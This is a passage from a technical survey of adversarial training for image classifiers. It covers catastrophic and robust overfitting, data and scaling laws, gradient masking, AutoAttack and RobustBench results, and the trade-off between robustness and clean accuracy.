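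Gradient alignment measures linearity as the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 for a linear function and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. When the network collapsed, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, where FGSM failed, the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step is −0.59.

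In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even with a budget of 32/255 and, in a separate test, over 200 epochs of training. But it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which removes much of FGSM's speed advantage. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins, which takes less compute. FGSM training then recovered repeatedly, even without random starts.

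A random start alone only delays the collapse. Networks trained by Andriushchenko and Flammarion with a budget of 10/255 still ended at 0% robust accuracy. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that, in longer training at the usual budget, a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

More recent papers investigate different possible causes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, the attack step starts to lower the loss on a few "abnormal" examples instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In this account, the trigger is the pattern the single-step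 attack leaves in the image.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) compared two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between them, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44 to 46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but about 70% or more of the robust accuracy disappeared. Because the loss is almost flat in this direction, training hardly pushes the weights back. Images with the smallest logit margins tended to lose their robustness first.

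This suggests resetting the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a loss that penalises differences between the logits for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching PGD training with weight averaging in about half the training time. However, this result comes from four runs, only one of which needed a reset. Resetting also failed for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too.

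In Pan's comparison of 19 published fast methods, FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, while the best of the newer methods reached about 50%. So single-step training can now roughly match PGD, but not in the form that Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020. A method that works on one dataset may also fail on another. One that penalises abnormal examples scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10 but averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points.

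### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training, it usually does no harm to train a large network for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training is different. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It had fallen to 48.6% by the end, although the robust loss on the training images kept improving. The same thing happened on other datasets:

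| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255, l2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255, l-infinity | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255, l-infinity | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, l-infinity | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Early stopping is the obvious remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. With a smaller network, the version they kept had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 points below the version that scored highest on the test set itself.

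This finding undercuts much of the apparent progress since 2017, including the lead of TRADES over plain PGD training. The published robust accuracy of 56.6% for TRADES came from a network saved shortly after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it scored 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same attack and with the network design they had used for TRADES.

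Weight decay, masking out a square of each image, and blending pairs of images are standard remedies for overfitting, but all left the network's robust accuracy below 53.1% at the end of training. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy, but they also got worse with longer training.

It's less clear why robust overfitting happens. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two main suspected causes from earlier studies: memorised examples, and sharp regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that networks gradually forget features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It found that the same forgetting happens much more suddenly in catastrophic overfitting. Even so, preventing catastrophic overfitting does not always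 prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign stopped the sudden collapse, but robust accuracy still declined slightly in longer runs.

Some later remedies target the suspected causes. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the min-max idea to the weights. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss and computes the update from there. This favours regions where the loss is flat. Softened labels replace a hard label of "100% cat" with something like 90% cat and 10% spread over the other classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Yu and colleagues with showing that hard labels often lead to robust overfitting, and with a method that takes the soft labels from the network's own predictions.

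Averaging a network's weights over training seems to help more than early stopping alone. In Pan's comparison, where the best version of each network was chosen on held-out images, PGD training reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes robust overfitting as a central failure and says early stopping and averaging only partly relieve it.

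### Why robustness needs more examples

A network may memorise its training images because it has too few of them. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, using a model in which each class is a fixed pattern plus Gaussian noise. An example with invented numbers shows why robust learning needs the extra data.

Suppose an image has 10,000 values. The pattern for "cat" is a fixed list of +1s and −1s, the pattern for "dog" has the opposite signs, and every value also gets random noise with a standard deviation of 7. The learner reverses the signs of the dog images, averages the training images and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. With only one training image, each weight is the true +1 or −1 plus an error of typical size 7. The classifier still gets about 98% of new images right, because the errors in the weights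 are unrelated to the new image and mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms.

If an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 0.5, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as with the earlier linear classifiers. The errors in the weights don't cancel in this sum, because each error increases the absolute size of its weight on average. The average absolute weight is 5.6, so the attack subtracts 2.8 per value from the score, while the pattern contributes only 1. Robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging over 20 training images shrinks the errors and reduces the average absolute weight to 1.5. The attack then subtracts only 0.75 per value, and robust accuracy rises to about 97%. In this example, robustness requires 20 times as much data as clean accuracy.

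The gap widens with image size. The number of examples this learner needs is roughly proportional to ε²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise grows with the image so that one example still gives 98% clean accuracy, σ² is proportional to the square root of the number of values in the image.

### Unlabelled and generated images

The extra examples in this model don't need labels. A classifier trained on one labelled image can label the next 20 with about 98% accuracy, and the learner can average those. Carmon and colleagues applied this idea to photographs in 2019. They used an ordinary classifier to label a large collection of unlabelled pictures, then ran adversarial training on those pictures together with the original data.

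Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra pictures. Its best version reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% without them. Of the remedies they tried, only the extra data clearly improved on early stopping. They also saw no severe robust overfitting, but robust accuracy fluctuated so much late in training that choosing a good stopping point still mattered.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can supply far more pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wang and colleagues used generated images in 2023 to reach 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is about 11 points above the result with unlabelled photographs, but generated images don't account for all of the difference, since the network was much larger and the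 test attack was stronger. Real photographs may not be necessary at this stage of training, since Bartoldson and colleagues got 71.7% with a network trained only on generated images.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked how far more compute could take this approach. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. Written a little more simply than in the paper, it is

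L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^q / D^β + E(1 + FID)^p

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. FID is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, with 0 as a perfect score. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the third, which is the TRADES loss that remains with unlimited compute. Better images lower this remaining loss, from 0.56 for one of the researchers' best generators to 0.48 for a perfect one. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of generated images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

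With more compute, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. By the formula, ten times the compute calls for about 3 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. The 2023 network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset by this standard. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute, reached 71.6%, nearly a point more. Using more compute and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, a record at the time, with 93.7% clean accuracy.

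The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This is around a billion times the compute of the paper's largest run, so we can have little confidence in the exact ceiling. The formula also assumes one family of networks and one training method, and better ones could change both the ceiling and the compute needed to reach it. The steep rise in compute needed for further gains is better supported, because it already appears in the measured range.

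*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that robustness improves slowly with network size. Across many types of network, each tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. But its tests used random changes, masks, added objects and image corruptions, not gradient attacks, so the results are not evidence for or against the 90% ceiling.

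### Attacked images that mislead people

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if some altered images no longer show what their label says. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the true label is therefore wrong for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10.

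If people would have labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but there were only three raters, all from the research team, and the attack targeted this particular network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 points that bad labels do not explain. Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images, which would mean that adversarial training sometimes teaches the network a wrong label.

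## How robust are adversarially trained image classifiers?

The best adversarially trained classifiers correctly label about 75% of CIFAR-10 images under attack with a budget of 8/255, and about 71% of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. These figures are upper bounds, like every robust accuracy measured by running attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. For example, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images looked robust under FGSM but failed completely under PGD.

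### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients do not lead an attack to the changes that would fool it, although such changes exist. It can easily happen by accident. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every image's label the same, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But for the picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, the softmax now gives "dog" a probability of about e^−200, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1, the loss and its gradient become exactly 0, and PGD has no direction in which to move. The measured robust accuracy would therefore go up.

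Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how common the problem was. They re-tested defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and broke seven, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026). Maini and colleagues report that the attacks were all stronger variations of PGD and appeared shortly after the conference had finished reviewing the papers. One technique, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), deals with components that block the gradient. It runs the real network forwards, but replaces the blocking component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

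Adversarial training with PGD survived this period, and in 2020 Maini and colleagues still described it as the only heuristic defence that seemed to have survived. But adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking. Talluri cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, penalty weights and learning rates.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak tests less likely. Its settings are fixed, so researchers can't weaken it by accident with a badly chosen step size. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly after all four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as follows:

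- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** aims at particular wrong classes. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". The loss divides one gap between logits by another, so rescaling the logits has no effect. In its simplest form, the ratio for the cat picture is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67, and it is still 0.67 after multiplying the logits by 100.
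- **Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works even if the gradients are useless.

In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues tested a robust network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. It labeled 46 correctly before any attack and 29 after a simple PGD attack, a robust accuracy of 58%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that to 54%, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss caused one more error, lowering it to 52%.

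Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Well-tested adversarially trained models lost less accuracy. The TRADES network, for example, scored 56.6% under 20-step PGD and 53.1% on RobustBench, the leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Four other published defences on the leaderboard score less than 2%.

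### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks can misjudge unusual defences, so RobustBench restricts what it accepts. By the rules of Croce and colleagues, a network must

1. have gradients with respect to the input that are generally not zero,
2. give the same output every time it receives the same image, and
3. classify an image without running an optimisation loop.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. In a randomised network, the gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Talluri describes how this inflated the measured robustness of diffusion-based purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image and removes it before classification. The measured robustness fell sharply once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws.

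The leaderboard also records results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Next to the AutoAttack result, it lists a "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. The two columns can differ enough to change which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard from July 2026, names a MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, 16 times the standard width) as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 75.28% is the AutoAttack result. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, an adaptive attack had already reduced it to 73.10%, which put the model in second place.

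*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. The operation replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so small changes to them have no effect on the output. But it also blocks gradients, so the adaptive attacks on the leaderboard used Auto-PGD with BPDA to get around this.

The next table shows four cases in which researchers added a component to a robust network and a later attack lowered the result. The last column gives the best known robust accuracy of the original network.

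| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Images crafted to fool the original network also fooled the version with this block, and together with AutoAttack they reduced its accuracy to 64.20%. In all four cases the extended network was less accurate than the original under attack, so the best available tests don't show that the additions made the networks more robust. The MeanSparse paper reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tested a small network with its own adaptive attack, which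 was stronger than ordinary PGD, and still found a significant improvement.

AutoAttack's results are much more reliable for networks without such components. When RobustBench lists a lower value than AutoAttack's for a single, ordinary adversarially trained network, the difference is at most 0.13 points. These small differences don't prove that AutoAttack comes close to the true worst case. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks that matched or beat it on 10 of 13 networks in the l-infinity norm and on 12 of 13 in the l2 norm, measured over the whole range of budgets. In the l2 comparison, their attacks also used fewer passes through the network.

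### Current robust accuracies

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has risen steadily. An ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy has 0.0% robust accuracy, and the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0%. The best networks had reached 65.9% by late 2020, and the best entry in April 2026, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 73.7%.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, have achieved a higher result. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained them with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images. Their largest model reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. They trained it for 10,000 epochs and kept the final version. With so many generated images, longer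 training helped instead of causing the decline that Rice and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not list the model. But it is a standard transformer with no added component to block gradients, so its result is more likely to hold up than MeanSparse's.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. They used a transformer with a billion weights and about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they trained mostly on small images with one PGD step, then briefly on full-size images with three. They tested on 5,000 images, as RobustBench does, so the sampling error is about 1.3 points in either direction.

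The averages in the table below are Bunzel's and cover all 186 robust models on the four leaderboards. The last column gives Wu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and Wang and colleagues' results for ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
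| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 71.0% |

On average, a robust classifier gets 269 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs wrong before any attack. An attacker can make it misclassify another 264, leaving 467 correct. With the model by Wang and colleagues, 710 stay correct under attack. The best transformer for CIFAR-10 gets 42 of 1,000 pictures wrong without an attack and another 208 wrong under AutoAttack, leaving 750 correct. The ImageNet results are for an attack budget half as large, so they don't show that ImageNet classifiers are nearly as robust as the best ones for CIFAR-10.

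### Larger budgets

Robust accuracy cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With an l-infinity budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No CIFAR-10 classifier can then have a robust accuracy above 10%, because it gives that grey picture a single label and each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set.

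Networks differ in how quickly their accuracy falls before that point, and a test at one budget can't show this difference. Scionis and colleagues therefore use attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. Sorting the images by the size of this change gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose fooling network A takes a change of 9/255 on each of five images, while fooling network B takes changes of 2/255, 6/255, 12/255, 16/255 and 20/255. At a budget of 8/255, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 60%. At 10/255, A drops to 0% while B stays at 60%.

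Rankings of real models also depend on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the l-infinity ranking. A lead of a point or two at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that a network is more robust in general.

### Other norms

Training against attacks in one norm gives uneven protection against attacks in others. Maini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. An l1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of an image's 3,072 values across the full brightness scale, or spread smaller changes over more of them.

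They also compared three ways of training on all three norms at once. The "MAX" method runs a separate PGD attack in each norm and trains on the altered image with the highest loss. "AVG" trains on all three altered images. Their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that tries one move in each norm at every step and keeps the move that raises the loss most, so it can switch between norms.

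| Trained on | Clean | l-infinity, 0.03 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| l1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

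The last column counts only images that the network labelled correctly under every attack. The l-infinity network was nearly as robust to l2 attacks as the l2 network, but its accuracy under l1 attacks was only 16.0%. An l1 attack can change a few values by up to the full brightness scale, 33 times the l-infinity limit of 0.03.

The l2 network's drop from 61.6% to 28.3% also suggests how robust a network is to changes beyond its training budget, since l-infinity changes of 0.03 can lie far outside the l2 budget.

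The l1 network shows that gradient masking can occur in adversarial training itself. It resisted l1 PGD reasonably well, but attacks that use only the network's predicted labels reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. Similarly, the l-infinity network on MNIST had 90.3% robust accuracy in its own norm but only 13.6% under l2 attacks and 4.2% under l1 attacks. Its first layer contained threshold filters like those Mądry and colleagues had found. Across the MNIST networks, such filters coincided with weakness against label-only attacks.

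Training on several norms works much better than training on one and relying on its robustness to transfer to the others. On CIFAR-10, MSD had 47.0% accuracy under all attacks, compared with 15.6% for the l-infinity network, but its l-infinity robustness was 2.7 points lower and its clean accuracy 2.2 points lower. The simpler methods, AVG and MAX, are less dependable. AVG beat MAX by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST MAX had 42.1% accuracy under all attacks and AVG had 34.9%. MSD was best on both datasets, with 58.4% on MNIST.

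Larger models may also transfer better to attacks they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet model only on l-infinity attacks, yet it beat the previous best l-infinity-trained models by 14.2 points under l2 attacks with a budget of 2 and by 12.9 points under l1 attacks with a budget of 75.

Robustness to these three norms does not cover many other changes, such as distortions of shape or colour. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

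## Why do robust classifiers lose accuracy on clean images?

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. On average, they lose between 4 and 14 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget. Researchers disagree about whether the data make this loss unavoidable or whether it comes from too few training images and imperfect training methods. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation, but nobody has yet removed the loss at the standard l-infinity budgets.

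### The size of the loss

Papers on robust training usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel therefore compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with several kinds of ordinary classifier. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy was, on average.

| Dataset and budget | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar design | Exactly the same design |
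|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The best and median ordinary models come from public leaderboards. They often use newer designs than the robust models, and some use huge collections of extra images, so these two columns don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The last column comes closest to isolating it. Its l-infinity figure for CIFAR-10 matches the drop in clean accuracy for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues.

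The column for similar designs is less reliable. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related network as a proxy. For example, the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel seems to have used this proxy's CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. One robust model with 75.13% clean accuracy is listed as 20.21 points worse than its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. WideResNet-40-8 has that accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. Some figure captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the average in the tables is 87.5%.

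Even the exact matches may understate the loss of accuracy on clean images. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, while the accuracies for ordinary models often come from the papers that introduced their designs. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with the original recipes, although better ones exist.

The loss in accuracy also varies a lot between models. Among the exact matches on CIFAR-10 it ranges from 2.2 to 15.8 points, and one robust ImageNet model is 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Over the same period, the best accuracy of an ordinary model rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

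### Predictive but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because the features that make a classifier accurate can also be the easiest to attack. They proved this for a simple artificial dataset.

Suppose there are two classes, cat (+1) and dog (−1). Every input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. (In general, d weak features have strength 3/√d.) The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean of the average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses only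 the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that much against the label. This moves the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs also uses the strong feature, with the best weight for it, and gets 99.95% of those inputs right. Under the same attack it is right less than 1% of the time, because the 10,000 weak features together outweigh the strong one.

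A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. No classifier can do better under attack, because beating 95% requires information from the weak features, and the attacker can turn those into pure noise by shifting each one by 0.03.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that high accuracy on clean inputs limits robust accuracy. If a classifier gets a share δ of clean inputs wrong, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. This is because the strong feature points to "cat" while the weak features point to "dog" in 500 of every 10,000 clean dogs and 9,500 of every 10,000 cats under attack, and the classifier can't tell these dogs and cats apart. If it has 99% clean accuracy, it gets 100 of the 10,000 dogs wrong. Even if all 100 are among the 500 confusing ones, it answers "cat" for only 20% of such inputs,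 so it gets 1,900 of the 10,000 attacked cats right, or 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

More training data would not help here, because the limits apply even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities.

Real classifiers show some of this behaviour. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding further pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the l-infinity change needed to fool a network shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. One reason could be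 that telling similar dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to small details. But these networks had no robust training, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost through such training.

### The distance between classes

The proof assumes that the attacker can make cats look like dogs within the budget. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues dispute that this happens with real images. They measured the l-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest training image of another class.

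| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, so changing both images by 8 steps can't make them the same. The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

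Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap makes perfect accuracy and robustness possible. Suppose that any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. If an attacker changes it by less than r, it is less than r from the cats and still more than r from the dogs, so the answer doesn't change.

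The classifier in this proof has to compare an image with every possible image of every class. With only the training images to compare against, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which will label a new image of a cat as a dog if the most similar training image shows a dog. The proof therefore doesn't show how to train a good classifier.

The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem, because data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from that model, the closest two with different labels would be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06, because at least one of the 10,000 noisy features almost always differs a lot by chance. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in that model overlap, since its noise has no upper limit, but a finite sample would not reveal this. They also acknowledge that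 their measurements don't guarantee a perfect classifier for the underlying distribution of images.

Training experiments on CIFAR-10 give more direct evidence that part of the loss is avoidable. A PGD-trained network correctly labelled 99.8% of its training images, and 93.5% of them under attack. On test images, its accuracy was only 83.5% without an attack and 43.5% under attack, while an ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy. So the PGD-trained network was large enough to fit the training images robustly, but it did not generalize well to new ones.

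Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training. With one setting of TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. They could not both have risen if the data forced a strict trade-off at that point. With the same setting on CIFAR-10, dropout added only 0.9 points to clean accuracy and 2.4 to robust accuracy, which left clean accuracy 7.4 points below that of the ordinary network.

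### Too few training images

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show that clean accuracy can fall because the training data are limited, even if a perfect robust classifier exists and the model can represent it. They reject the assumption of Tsipras and colleagues that no classifier is both accurate and robust, arguing that people are both because adversarial changes to images are too small for them to notice. They also reject Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 suggestion that such a classifier exists but the model is too simple to represent it, since deep networks can fit even random labels.

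Their example uses linear regression. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three measurements, with true weights (1, 0, 2). The only training example has the measurements (0, 0, 1) and the answer 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest set, (0, 0, 2). Now suppose we add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer of 1. The smallest set that fits both is (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight has improved from 0 to 0.5, but the second, which was right by luck, is now wrong.

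Whether the extra example helps or hurts depends on the test data. If the first two measurements both have a mean square of 1, the extra example halves the average squared error from 1 to 0.5. If the second measurement instead has a mean square of 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the extra example is still correct. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit and the error would be zero.

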